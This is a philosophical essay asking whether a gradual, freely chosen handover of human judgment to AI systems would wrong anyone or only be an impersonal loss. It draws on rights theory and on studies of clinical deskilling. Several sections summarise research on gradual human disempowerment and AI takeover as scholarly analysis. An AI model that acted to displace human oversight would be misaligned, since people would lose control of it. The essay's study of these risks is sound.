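# If humanity stops exercising judgment: a wrong to persons or an impersonal loss?

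## What it would mean for humanity to stop judging

Moral philosophers distinguish between wronging a person and making the world worse. Breaking a promise wrongs the person to whom it was made. If a man lets the only score of a minor opera rot in his cellar, he may have done something regrettable, but it is hard to name anyone he has wronged. This distinction matters for a future that artificial intelligence (AI) has made easier to imagine, in which people willingly hand their important decisions to AI systems, with good results, until no human being can make such decisions any more. That might violate somebody's rights, or it might only be a loss, as when a craft dies out. There may also be a third possibility, since making a claim against someone itself seems to require judgment.

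Whether the loss is a wrong or an impersonal bad affects who can complain about it and how it weighs against other considerations. The victim of a wrong has a complaint of her own. She can demand an apology or compensation, go to court if the law recognises her claim, forgive the other party, or release them beforehand. An impersonal bad makes the world worse even if it is worse for no one. People have reasons to prevent it, and a legislature can act on those reasons with subsidies or school curricula, but it gives no one a personal complaint. Those reasons must also be weighed against all others, including the lives that better decisions would save, whereas most people think a right holds against at least some competing reasons.

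### Judgment and four ways to lose it

Judgment here means weighing reasons to decide what to believe or do when no rule settles the matter, and answering for the decision. A doctor exercises judgment when she decides whether a frail man of eighty-eight should have an operation and when she explains her reasons to his daughter, but not when she reads a dose off a table.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a related distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He used "reckoning" for the manipulation of representations, however powerful, by a system with no commitment to whether the world is as represented. Judgment, for Smith, is deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and fitted to the situation, and only a being for whom something is at stake can do it. He thought that the AI systems of the time reckoned but did not judge, and he saw no way for them to come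 to judge, though he did not claim in the book that only humans can. This standard is demanding. People fall below it daily, a fair amount of professional work looks like reckoning on inspection, and Smith offers no test for deciding which tasks require judgment. A utilitarian, for whom the right act is the solution to a maximisation problem, might reject the distinction altogether.

Still, the distinction shows that "handing over judgment" could describe two different events. If AI systems only reckon, they will make decisions after the handover, but judgment will disappear from the world. If they judge, judgment will survive, though humans will no longer do it. This difference should matter to someone who thinks the loss is impersonal, because a world where machines judge has lost less. It matters less to the question of rights, since a person with a right to judge would not obviously be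 satisfied that something else was judging in her place.

"Losing judgment" is also ambiguous, in at least four ways. People might lose the capacity to judge, the exercise of it, the authority to have their decisions count, or the shared practice of asking one another for reasons and giving them. People can already have one of these without another. A retired magistrate has the capacity but no longer has the authority. A constitutional monarch who signs every bill ministers send has authority but exercises no judgment in using it, and the heir to a shipping firm who cannot read its accounts has authority without capacity. A castaway judges every day, about water, weather and whether to build a raft, but has no one to exchange reasons with.

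The exercise of judgment, the capacity for it, the shared practice and the authority to decide tend to go together in the long run. Exercise maintains the capacity, the practice passes it on to children, and authority gives people a reason to make the effort. But some would be much harder to restore than others. A parliament could quickly return the authority to decide, but it could not restore the capacity by legislation, and no single person, however able, could keep up the practice alone.

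*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three conditions that writers often group together as disempowerment. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a flourishing life, which includes food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. This is roughly a loss of authority, and it could happen to people who reason very well. Conversely, people could in principle keep every vote they ever had but lose the ability to judge what to vote for. Bales mostly leaves aside how bad any of these conditions would be.

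### The peaceful handover

The test case is a hypothetical peaceful handover, in which people freely pass all consequential judgments to AI systems that decide at least as well as they do, and the human ability to judge dies out over three generations.

The process begins with adults who can judge as well as people ever could. AI systems come to decide at least as well as these adults about surgery, child custody, criminal sentences, investments, treaties, and what to do about a parent who can no longer live alone. People notice and hand over the decisions one kind at a time. At this stage, they could still take back any of these decisions.

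Their children grow up among adults who seldom decide anything important. Medical and law schools stop teaching students to weigh hard cases, since no graduate will ever have to. Parents who were once good at judging have few occasions to show their children how. Some young people learn judgment anyway, from grandparents or books, but most of them stop using it.

By the third generation, nobody is left to teach judgment. People still talk, make friends, fall in love, prefer one kind of music to another, and follow good advice. They are healthy and safe. But they cannot take an important open question, weigh the reasons on each side, decide it, and answer for their decision. They could not resume making such decisions even if the law allowed it.

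The story involves three groups of people. *Delegators* can judge but choose to stop; they include most of the first generation and those in the second who acquire the ability and then drop it. *Holdouts* want to go on judging with others after most people have stopped. A holdout can still deliberate alone, but she has no jury to sit on and no opponents who will answer her. *Successors* are born later and never acquire the ability to judge; they are some of the second generation and all of the third. A complaint that one group could make may not be available to another. Delegators agreed to the change, while holdouts refused it and saw it happen around them. Nobody asked the successors, and most of them would never have been born if history had gone differently.

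We stipulate good outcomes and the absence of force to isolate whatever is wrong with the loss of judgment itself. Without these stipulations, the case would be too easy, because it could include wrongs that any view would recognize. If the AI systems sent innocent people to prison, they would be the instruments of a wrong to those people, as a bad human court would be. If a government forbade citizens to deliberate, it would wrong them by oppressing them. If the whole process ended in human extinction, the people killed would have as strong a complaint as anyone could have.

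One difficulty with the stipulations, though, concerns domination. Bales mentions a basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions with the team's consent; the coach has power over the players without disempowering them. In the first generation, the AI systems look much like the coach. But on an account of domination associated with the political philosopher Philip Pettit, illegitimate power dominates people even if nobody ever uses it against them, and by the third generation no human being can check what the systems do. So we must also stipulate that something other than human vigilance keeps the systems answerable to human interests. A reader who finds that incredible will conclude that the successors are wronged because they are dominated, which is a different reason from the loss of judgment.

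The word "freely" also raises a difficulty. Here it means that no one threatens or deceives anyone, and that a person who keeps judging for herself gives up only the advantages that others gain by stopping. The prospect of missing those advantages still puts pressure on her to stop, and it is disputed whether a choice made under such pressure is free enough to count as consent.

### Harm, wrong and bad

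Ordinary speech uses "harm", "wrong" and "bad" more or less interchangeably, and the peaceful handover is a case where that causes trouble.

*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) defends a common account on which a person suffers harm when things go worse for her than they otherwise would have. On this account, a runner who comes second in a fair race is harmed by the winner's running, because she would otherwise have had the medal and the prize money. Yet nobody has wronged her. John Stuart Mill made the general point in *On Liberty* about examinations and overcrowded professions, where one person benefits from another's wasted effort. Mill wrote that society recognizes no right, "either legal or moral", for disappointed competitors to be spared this.

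A person can also be wronged without being harmed. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who enters your house while you are out, without damaging the lock, naps in your bed in clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves everything as it was. You never find out, and your day goes exactly as it would have otherwise. Yet nearly everyone agrees that he has wronged you, because it was your house and you had not let him in.

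Something may also be bad without harming or wronging anyone. For example, damp might destroy a fine wall painting in an abandoned chapel that no living person knew about and no one would have found. If this loss is bad, it is not bad for anyone in particular. Some philosophers deny that it is bad at all, and whether human judging has this kind of impersonal value is also disputed.

Each of these cases has a parallel in the handover. Since the AI systems decide at least as well, it is hard to find harm in the handover unless being unable to judge is itself a way of being worse off. The nap in the stranger's bed shows that a wrong need not involve harm, so the stipulation of good outcomes does not settle whether the handover wrongs anyone, as it nearly would if every wrong required a harm. The holdouts do lose something they valued, but so did the runner, so the loss alone does not establish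 their complaint. For the successors, even what counts as harm is unclear. One standing objection to the comparative account of harm comes from the non-identity problem, which is that an act seems unable to harm people who would never have existed without it.

To wrong someone, in the sense used from here on, is to breach a duty owed to that particular person, who then has a complaint of her own. Such a breach turns a loss into a wrong. A duty that one person owes to another is called directed, while an undirected duty binds someone but is owed to no one in particular. de Kenessey (2019) illustrates the directed kind with a sand castle: if I trample the one you carefully built, I have not merely done wrong, I have wronged *you*. The person owed the duty has, as Jonker puts it in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, a special standing that others lack. Bystanders can deplore the trampling,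 but it is for you to demand that I help rebuild or to tell me to forget about it.

Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, distinguishes doing wrong from wronging someone by their logical form. "X did wrong in doing A" relates one agent to a standard. "X wronged Y by doing A" relates two agents, and can be restated as "Y had a right against X that X not do A." Outside considerations do not easily override what X owes Y. It would be wrong to kill a woman because she is ahead of you on the waiting list for law school, and it would also be wrong to kill her so that her organs could save five patients, since the nobler purpose does not cancel what you owe her.

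It is easy to mistake an undirected duty for a directed one when the description of the act mentions a person. Suppose someone questions you in a way he has no right to, and you answer with a lie. You may rightly be ashamed, since honesty requires more than justice does, but you do not seem to have wronged him. In Thompson's phrase, he is "the occasion, not the victim" of your lapse. The same caution applies to the handover. A sentence such as "they let judgment die out, and left their grandchildren without it" mentions the grandchildren without implying that anyone owed them anything.

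Thompson also recounts a dispute about promises that is even closer to the case of judging. John Rawls explained the duty to keep a promise as a duty to do one's part in a fair and useful practice. A. I. Melden and T. M. Scanlon objected that this lets everyone in the practice reproach the promise-breaker equally, and so overlooks the special position of the person he made the promise to. Judging is also a practice that benefits a great many people, and a duty to keep it going might resemble the duty to recycle, which is real but isn't owed to anyone in particular. Anyone who holds that the handover wrongs people has to identify both who does the wrong and who suffers it. Theories of rights disagree about whether a duty is owed to a person because it serves some interest of hers or because she has control over it.

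### How far the case is from present fact

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their civilisation without any machine seizing it. On its account, economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but more because these systems have always needed human work and thought. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Once AI can do the work and the thinking, that reason weakens, and so does the leverage behind votes and strikes. Firms that keep close human oversight lose ground to firms that do not. The loss of control spreads beyond the economy as companies use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion in favour of replacing more people. In the end, people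 can no longer command resources or affect outcomes in any meaningful way, and might not be able to secure even the means of survival.

The peaceful handover differs from this story because it lacks the bad ending and most of the compulsion. It most resembles the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, while their influence shrinks toward nothing. (In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs.) Even if the quality of life never fell, they write, this would be "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. They describe the loss in impersonal terms, without identifying anyone who has a complaint, and they expressly leave aside whether the systems they discuss are just.

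*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the argument, finding that it and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. The handover openly stipulates the same thing, but it is a useful test of what people owe one another even if it isn't a forecast.

Delegation alone does not amount to the final stage either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves the term "permanent human disempowerment" for a condition in which humanity has lost both its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it, and allows that this could happen amid material prosperity. People who delegate are not in that condition if they keep the right to decide, alternatives, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By this standard, the first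 generation of the handover is not permanently disempowered, but the third is.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) counts as delegation only cases where someone adopts an AI system's answer into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or reduced deliberation. Asking a chatbot for background information does not qualify. The paper cites evidence that growing numbers of people consult AI systems about health, law, money and personal troubles, but most of the studies measure willingness or self-reported use, and widespread delegation in the strict sense has not been established. The paper also reports that there is almost no research on how repeated delegation affects the ability to deliberate.

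*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured decline in doctors' skill after AI arrived. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the tool. The study looked only at examinations done without it, and compared roughly three months before its introduction with three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool came in, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without the tool, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

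This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison was not randomised. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting lists and nearly doubled the number of examinations in the later period, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, said in a Scientific American report that more studies must confirm the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in this study. The tool did not obviously improve detection either. With its help, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than their unaided rate before it was introduced, so on this measure the Polish case lacks the good results stipulated for the handover.

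A Norwegian trial that Mori also co-authored found no significant loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Among the experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres was 28.3% at the start and 27.2% at the end, a difference well within chance. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the tool and showed no significant change once it was gone. This is compatible with the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill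 may fade after the tool is withdrawn.

Spotting a polyp on a screen takes a trained eye and sustained attention, but it differs from judgment because the doctor doesn't weigh reasons against each other. The more important difference between these studies and the handover is that every doctor in them had already learned the job. A skill weakened by disuse may return with practice, so a delegator who changed her mind in time might recover hers. The successors have no earlier skill to recover, so their condition depends on whether anyone still trains people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to invest in human ability at it, and may stop doing so before the AI is ready.

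## Which interests in human judgment could ground a right

A person who still exercises judgment and complains that everyone around her has stopped must point to a duty that somebody owed her. Three accounts of what makes a duty owed to a person are relevant here because they differ on which interests in judgment, and which people, such duties protect.

### Three tests for a wrong to someone

The most widely cited account of rights is Raz's (1988) in *The Nature of Rights*, which holds that someone has a right when, other things being equal, some aspect of her well-being is reason enough to put another person under a duty. For example, we can know from a child's interest in education that somebody has a duty to see that she learns, before we have settled whether the duty falls on her parents or on the state.

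Many interests are not enough to ground a right. A lonely widower would be happier if the woman next door played chess with him on Sundays, but he has no right to this kindness. Raz also requires that the duty make a significant difference to the interest, and that competing considerations not defeat it. On his view, everyone has a right to free expression, but nobody has a right to libel if other people's interest in their reputation outweighs the case for free speech there.

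Preda (2024), in *Interest-Based Rights, Peremptoriness, and Exclusionary Reasons*, quotes Raz's complaint that writers who defend new rights dwell on how valuable something is, with "little concern to show why others are subject to duties". Preda also finds an odd result in Raz's own account. If a child is drowning and the only bystander could save him only at great risk to her own life, then on Raz's account she has no duty to save him, so he has no right against her. Preda thinks it more plausible that the child has a right and the bystander justifiably infringes it. This difference matters for the handover. If keeping humans in charge of surgery would lead to many deaths, then on Raz's account a person who wanted human surgeons to go on deciding may never have had a right to that, in which case nobody owes her even an apology.

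Raz's view that rights generate new duties as circumstances change is more helpful to her. The right to take part in politics is old, but he argues that it is only in modern states, with their enormous bureaucracies, that it requires governments to publish their plans beforehand and their reasons afterwards. So it proves little that no traditional list of rights mentions the survival of human judgment, since nothing threatened it until recently.

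H. L. A. Hart thought that to have a right is to control someone else's duty, not to benefit from it. Suppose a man promises his friend that he will look after the friend's mother. The mother benefits, but the friend holds the right, because the friend can insist on the promise or release the man from it. Hart later called the right-holder "a small scale sovereign". Pomona College's *A Choice Theory of Rights* (2024) sets out this view, known as the "will" or "choice" theory, for students.

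The theory fits promises and property well. It fits babies poorly, because they cannot release anyone from a duty. Hart agreed that adults have duties not to mistreat babies but thought that talk of babies' rights added nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes another problem, which is that under the theory nobody could have a right they cannot waive, such as the right not to be enslaved. The most important point for the handover is that Hart argued for only one general right, the equal right of everyone capable of choice to be free from coercion. Any other right has to come from a promise or some other particular relationship, such as that between parent and child.

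In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposed a contractualist theory of what makes acts wrong. On this theory, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. To apply the test, we take a principle that would permit the act and compare the strongest objection anyone would have to living under it with the strongest objection anyone would have to a principle forbidding the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* names utilitarianism as the view's main rival. A utilitarian adds up everyone's gains and losses, whereas Scanlon considers each person's objections separately. Darwall explains in *Contractualism, Root and Branch* that well-being matters in this scheme because a person could reasonably reject an argument that gave hers no weight.

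The objection must also be personal, meaning that it concerns what the principle would do to the objector or to somebody on whose behalf she objects. Impersonal values do not count, so the beauty of the wall painting in the abandoned chapel gives nobody a ground for rejecting a principle that lets people leave it to the damp. Likewise, if human judgment is only impersonally valuable, the handover cannot be wrong in Scanlon's sense, however great the loss. Scanlon did not conclude that such losses are unimportant, because he was describing only the part of morality that concerns what people owe each other. Impersonal value can still support an objection indirectly, because a person may have good reason to build her life around something that has it, and a principle that stopped her would burden her. A holdout who has given her life to medicine as a craft could object on that ground.

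### Running one's own life

The most familiar reason to care about judgment is that people want to decide for themselves how to live. James Griffin built a theory of human rights on this thought in *On Human Rights* (2008). Human beings can form a picture of a worthwhile life and try to live it. Griffin called this normative agency and understood human rights as protections for it. To be an agent in his sense, a person must choose her own path without someone or something else controlling her. The choice must be real, which takes some education, information and resources. Others must also not forcibly stop her from pursuing the life she chooses.

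Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, points out that Griffin and Raz both count autonomy as an ingredient of well-being, so this interest easily fits Raz's definition. He also gives a good example of why autonomy matters even to people who choose badly. We have reason to pick our own life partners rather than leave the choice to a kind parent or a benevolent government data analyst, even if we reasonably believe they would choose better.

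Everyone therefore has a duty not to force or trick a person out of her own decisions, and parents and the state have a duty to give children the education they need to make real choices. The peaceful handover respects the first duty, because we have stipulated that nobody forces or tricks anyone. Holdouts still run their own lives and can refuse the operation the system recommends, take the job it advises against, and marry whom they like.

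Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that autonomy consists partly in its exercise. On this view, a delegator who could run her own life, and whom everyone respects as able to, still lacks part of her autonomy if she never does. They also think that people can wrong themselves by failing to respect their own capacities. They may be right, though Hart denied that we have rights against ourselves. Even if a delegator wrongs herself, that gives her no complaint against anyone else.

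Laitinen and Sahlgren base the demand for respect for autonomy on a person's potential as well as her developed abilities. If only people who are in fact autonomous could make that demand, a society that brought some people up never to become autonomous would escape criticism. On that reasoning, a child of the third generation has a claim to the upbringing that would have turned her potential into an ability, and her parents, her teachers and the state failed her by not providing it. This is the most likely breach of a right so far. But Laitinen and Sahlgren have in mind people whom sexism, racism or caste holds back while others flourish. Everyone a successor knows is in the same position as she is, so she would have to complain of deprivation, not unequal treatment. She would also have to answer the objection that without the handover she would probably never have existed.

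### The right to a human decision

People also have an interest in how others judge them. A prisoner awaiting sentence may care whether a human being decides, and so may a patient whose insurer is deciding whether to pay for a life-saving treatment. Several writers argue for a moral right to a human decision, which is roughly a right not to have a machine alone decide matters of great consequence for one's life. Their arguments differ, but we can assemble from them something like this:

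1. Every person has dignity, part of which lies in her capacity to weigh reasons and act on them.
2. A decision that gravely affects her respects this dignity only if the decider grasps the reasons that bear on her case, moral ones included, and decides because of them.
3. It respects her dignity only if the decider can also answer to her for it.
4. AI systems cannot do both of these things.
5. Her interest in a decision of this kind is weighty enough to put others under a duty to provide it.
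6. So she has a right that a human being decide.

Few people dispute the premise about dignity. Tasioulas locates dignity partly in the ability to step back from one's desires and habits and assess a course of action on its merits. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, appeals to recognition respect, the respect people deserve simply because they are moral agents. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, finds similar ideas in lawmakers' justifications, including that algorithms lack empathy and replace people with their "data shadows".

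Tasioulas introduces the point about grasping reasons with a passage from Plato's *Laws*. Plato describes a slave doctor who hurries from patient to patient, prescribes whatever trial and error has taught him, and explains nothing. The free doctor studies the disease, discusses it with the patient and his friends, and prescribes no treatment until the patient consents. Tasioulas likens the slave doctor to a machine-learning system trained on a large amount of data. Such a system can reach the right answer for reasons that don't justify it. One program learned to distinguish pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies by relying on whether there was snow. Another, Lex Machina, apparently predicts success in American patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. Nobody should lose a patent because of her law firm's name, even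 if she would have lost it anyway.

Tasioulas argues that the reasons in a system's legal opinion must have produced its decision, so writing a flawless opinion afterwards would not be enough. This part of his case bears most directly on systems that write fluent legal prose. Human judges also make up their minds first and find the reasons later. Tasioulas replies that a human judge might at least decide for the reasons given, so there is something to hope for. But that possibility does little to help a defendant whose judge ruled against him out of instant dislike.

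People also have an interest in someone answering for a decision. A human judge commits herself to the law and to her verdict as what the law requires, and the losing party can hold her to that. Tasioulas thinks this is part of why people want their day in court even when they expect to lose. Someone will always be responsible for designing and deploying an AI system, but that person answers to everyone it affects as a group and does not answer for the decision in a particular case. Susienka argues that even when a decision to send a man to prison for life is correct, somebody should "bear the moral weight" of doing that to him, aware of what it means for his life, and an official who only passes on a machine's output does not do so. She also holds that a person deserves a judgment about her own case and not a report about people who resemble her, because we can learn nothing about an individual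 from probability. That goes too far, since a good doctor tells her patient how often an operation succeeds in people like him, and he is right to want to know.

The premise about what AI systems cannot do is the one most likely to fail in the handover. Tasioulas holds that AI as he knew it could not make commitments, because it could not stand back and ask whether to make them, and he expected the same of more general systems whose goals come from their programmers. Susienka adds that AI lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. In Smith's terms, both think AI reckons rather than judges. But the handover leaves open whether its systems judge. If they do, a defendant could have a nonhuman decider who grasps the reasons and answers for them. Susienka's fallback is that such a system would still lack the obligations human beings have to one another as doctor and patient,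 or as fellow citizens. An abstract on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's listing of talks, distinguishes human dignity, the desire for a judge who can grasp and explain moral reasons, and democratic values as possible grounds. A machine with the right capacities would satisfy the desire for such a judge, so only the other grounds could then support a right to a specifically *human* decision.

Even if machines only reckon, the right faces a serious objection that a more accurate machine would better serve the person being judged. Tasioulas reports several versions of this objection. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would in principle let AI systems replace judges once a panel of expert lawyers found the systems' opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges, because he thinks only the result matters. Richard Susskind, who writes on the future of the courts, calls it a fallacy to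 assume that a machine can do human work only by copying how humans do it. Human judging can also be erratic. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein cite a study of the American asylum system, which allocated applications to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. An applicant who drew the harsher judge would gain little from that judge's ability to answer for the decision.

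Susienka's argument concerns cases where the machine would reach the same conclusion as a human expert. It is strong there because the person loses an answerable decision and gains no accuracy. It is much weaker when the machine is more accurate, because the same person has an interest in both an answerable decision and a correct one. If she faces deportation to a country where she may be killed, a correct decision matters more to her. Scanlon's test gives a similar result. An innocent man whom a human judge convicts and a machine would have acquitted would have the strongest objection to insisting on human judges, and it is hard to think of an equally strong objection from someone whom a machine judges correctly. Delay can also matter. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and for some people in those queues the alternative to a machine's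 decision may be no decision.

Tasioulas accepts that better results could outweigh what people lose when a machine decides, and he expects the balance to differ between areas of law. Susienka also allows exceptions, for instance for people who have faced bias from human officials and would prefer a machine. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who herself prefers the algorithm, says that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge, even knowing that a human might make more errors. These differing preferences are a reason to let each person insist on the right or waive it, and Hart's theory best describes rights of that kind.

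If people can waive the right to a human decision, the handover does not breach it at first. Courts, hospitals and public agencies would have to provide a human decider to anyone who asked, and people who choose to delegate do not ask. Someone who did ask, and was refused while capable people were still available, would have a complaint. By the third generation, no one could grant such a request. Shany argues that the right, which many countries' laws already contain in some form, is well on its way to becoming a universal human right, held regardless of status or conduct. If that is correct, later generations have the right too, even though nobody alive can honour it.

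### Being judged and judging

Even if the argument succeeds, it gives defendants and patients a right to a human decision and institutions a duty to provide one. A country could fulfill that duty with a few thousand well-trained people while everyone else gave up judging for good. Another country would violate the right if it handed its courts and hospitals to machines, even if its citizens went on deciding hard questions in their families, businesses and town meetings.

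The right does not belong to the people who do the deciding, either. Kahneman and his co-authors observe that officials often cherish their discretion and may feel humiliated when they lose it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, a judge's interest in sentencing a convict to life in prison could not justify giving her the power to do it. The closest parallel may be a journalist's right to protect her sources. Raz bases this right on the public's need for information. The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that the journalist's own interest is then not sufficient to ground the right, as Raz's definition requires it to be. Whoever is right, a claim based on the public's need ends when the need does, so human judges would lose such a claim to go on judging if the public no longer needed them.

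Susienka argues that people who outsource grave decisions degrade their own dignity, because their abilities shrink along with their sense of responsibility for their society. Of these arguments, hers comes closest to supporting a claim to go on judging, but it is hard to find a directed duty in it. A doctor who demeans herself by passing on a machine's verdict has not breached a duty to other doctors, even to one who still exercises judgment and would have liked colleagues who did the same. Raz notes that people can show disrespect, for example through insults, without violating any right, even when the disrespect denies someone's status as a person. Disrespect towards oneself gives anyone else even less basis for claiming a right.

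The interests do overlap in one respect. Tasioulas values what he calls reciprocity, in which citizens guide their conduct by the same laws that officials apply, and a trial is a dialogue between people who can both weigh reasons. That dialogue requires a defendant who can judge. A human judge who explained a sentence to a successor would be appealing to an ability the successor had never developed. So the right to a human decision is worth most to people who can judge for themselves.

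A right to a human decision also requires people trained to make one, much as a right to education requires teachers. If people in the future will have this right, people now have a duty to provide that training. We can't blame the third generation for failing to do what has become impossible. If anyone failed that generation, it was the people who closed the parts of the medical and law schools that taught judgment. But they owed this duty to future defendants and patients, not to would-be judges, and they could have met it by training enough judges.

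### A share in governing

An interest in taking part in government comes closer to what a holdout wants, because citizens who govern themselves have to judge. John Dewey, whom Susienka quotes, thought that democracy needs every mature person to help form the values by which people live together, for the general good and for each person's own development. Exclusion can also be an insult. If everyone is responsible for making society just, then shutting a woman out of political decisions treats her as someone who does not share that responsibility.

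This interest supports a duty on the state and its officials to let each adult vote and stand for office on equal terms, and to give reasons for what the government does. It does not oblige fellow citizens to think hard before they vote.

Whether handing political decisions to AI systems breaches the duty depends on how the handover happens. In a 2021 poll that Susienka cites, more than half of Europeans said they would support replacing some legislators with AI. Suppose that 95% of citizens went further and voted to abolish elections and let AI systems legislate. The other 5% would lose their share in government without having given it up, and a majority cannot waive a right that belongs to someone else. Everyone's share would still be equal, but that does not answer the objection, because no one would have any share at all.

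Now suppose that elections continue, but nearly everyone votes as the systems advise. The holdout can still stand for office and argue in public, but she loses every time. The supporters of many small parties also lose every time, and they have no complaint of this kind against the voters who prefer someone else. Only this version counts as free in the stipulated sense, so the peaceful handover does not breach the holdout's right to a share in government. By the third generation, however, the right has lost its use, because people can vote and the government may still publish its reasons, but no one can assess them. If the successors have a complaint about that, it is about how they were raised, not about being excluded from government.

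### Living among people who judge

A holdout can run her own life, and she has a vote. She may instead miss living among people who argue about what to do, decide, and answer for their decisions.

Raz, drawing on Scanlon, distinguishes three interests that support freedom of speech. Speakers have an interest in communicating, audiences in having others free to communicate with them, and third parties in living in a society where communication is free, even if they do not wish to communicate themselves. Judgment serves a similar range of people. Someone who never goes to court may still gain from living where others weigh evidence and change their minds in public. One drawback of automated courts, according to Tasioulas, is that people would lose a setting for shared endeavour and individual excellence.

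With free speech, however, third-party interests mainly strengthen the *speaker's* right. They support a duty not to silence people who want to speak, but nobody infers that a shy man has a duty to speak up. Everyone has a parallel duty not to stop others from judging, and the handover does not breach it. The holdout has a complaint only if her interest gives every capable adult a duty to keep judging, whether or not they want to. If that duty exists, the handover breaches it completely.

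The holdout's benefiting from other people's judging does not by itself give them a duty to continue. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person whose spouse holds a winning lottery ticket has a powerful interest in the payout but no right that the lottery pay her spouse. Her claim faces a further difficulty on Raz's account, since one delegator who took up judging again would make little difference to a practice that needs a great many people, while the demand on him would be heavy. Hart's theory would have the holdout decide whether her neighbours may stop deliberating, and it is hard to see where she would get that authority unless they had promised her something. Scanlon's test leaves the most room for her claim. It would compare the burden of having no one left to reason with and the burden of being morally forbidden to stop judging.

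## Consent and the missing wrongdoer

Anyone accused of taking part in the handover has two natural replies. The first is that the people who stopped judging agreed to stop, and we do not wrong people by doing what they freely accept. The second is that there was no wrongdoer, because no single decision to delegate destroyed anything. The first reply could answer only the delegators' own complaints, while the second would answer everyone's, including those of the holdouts and the successors.

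### What consent covers

Under the legal maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, a willing party suffers no wrong. This is why a surgeon may cut into a patient who has agreed to the operation, and why a boxer cannot complain about a fair punch. If delegators ever had a claim to have their own judgment preserved, then under this maxim they seem to have waived it.

*Obligations to Oneself*, Daniel Muñoz's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says Aristotle's claim that nobody suffers injustice voluntarily is too strong. A burglar still wrongs a householder who decided against an elaborate alarm system knowing that this made a burglary more likely, because she accepted a risk without giving him permission. Likewise, a delegator might accept the decline of her judgment in exchange for better medical advice without releasing anyone from a duty to prevent that decline. But the burglar already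 owed the householder a duty to stay out, and to show that she was wronged, the delegator would have to identify somebody who owed her a duty to keep up her judgment while she neglected it.

In chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, Mill discusses a man who sells himself into slavery. Most countries that Mill called civilised would treat the contract as void, and he agrees with them. He argues that we leave people's voluntary choices alone because a man's choice is evidence that what he chooses is at least endurable to him, and because he usually serves his own good best by pursuing it in his own way. But a man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty. From then on, his remaining a slave is no evidence that he finds slavery endurable, because he cannot leave. So the usual reason for respecting his choice no longer applies. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that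 he be "free not to be free".

Mill saw that this reasoning applies well beyond slavery, and that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some limit on their freedom. He cared whether they could later withdraw, and doubted that any contract, except perhaps one about money, should rule that out entirely.

By this standard, the early delegators' choice is acceptable. They have signed no contract and can go back to making any decision themselves, so continuing to delegate is evidence that they are content. That evidence weakens as their skill fades, and it disappears once they could not resume if they wanted to. A court can free the slave by refusing to enforce his contract, but it cannot restore a woman's forgotten ability to weigh evidence, and she has no master whose claim it could reject. Mill also might not have called her loss a loss of liberty. Later in the chapter he recommends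 jury service and local self-government partly because they exercise people's judgment, and he classes these as questions of development, not of liberty.

Consent may also be limited because some rights are inalienable, meaning that their holders cannot give them up. Kant thought that nobody may renounce enlightenment for good, even for himself, which would make something close to judgment inalienable. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, suggests that some duties are too important for anyone to waive, at least for trivial reasons. On this view, someone who tortures you for fun wrongs you even if you agreed to it. Muñoz admits that he cannot derive this idea from any theory of rights, and on some theories, such as Hillel Steiner's, people can waive every duty owed to them.

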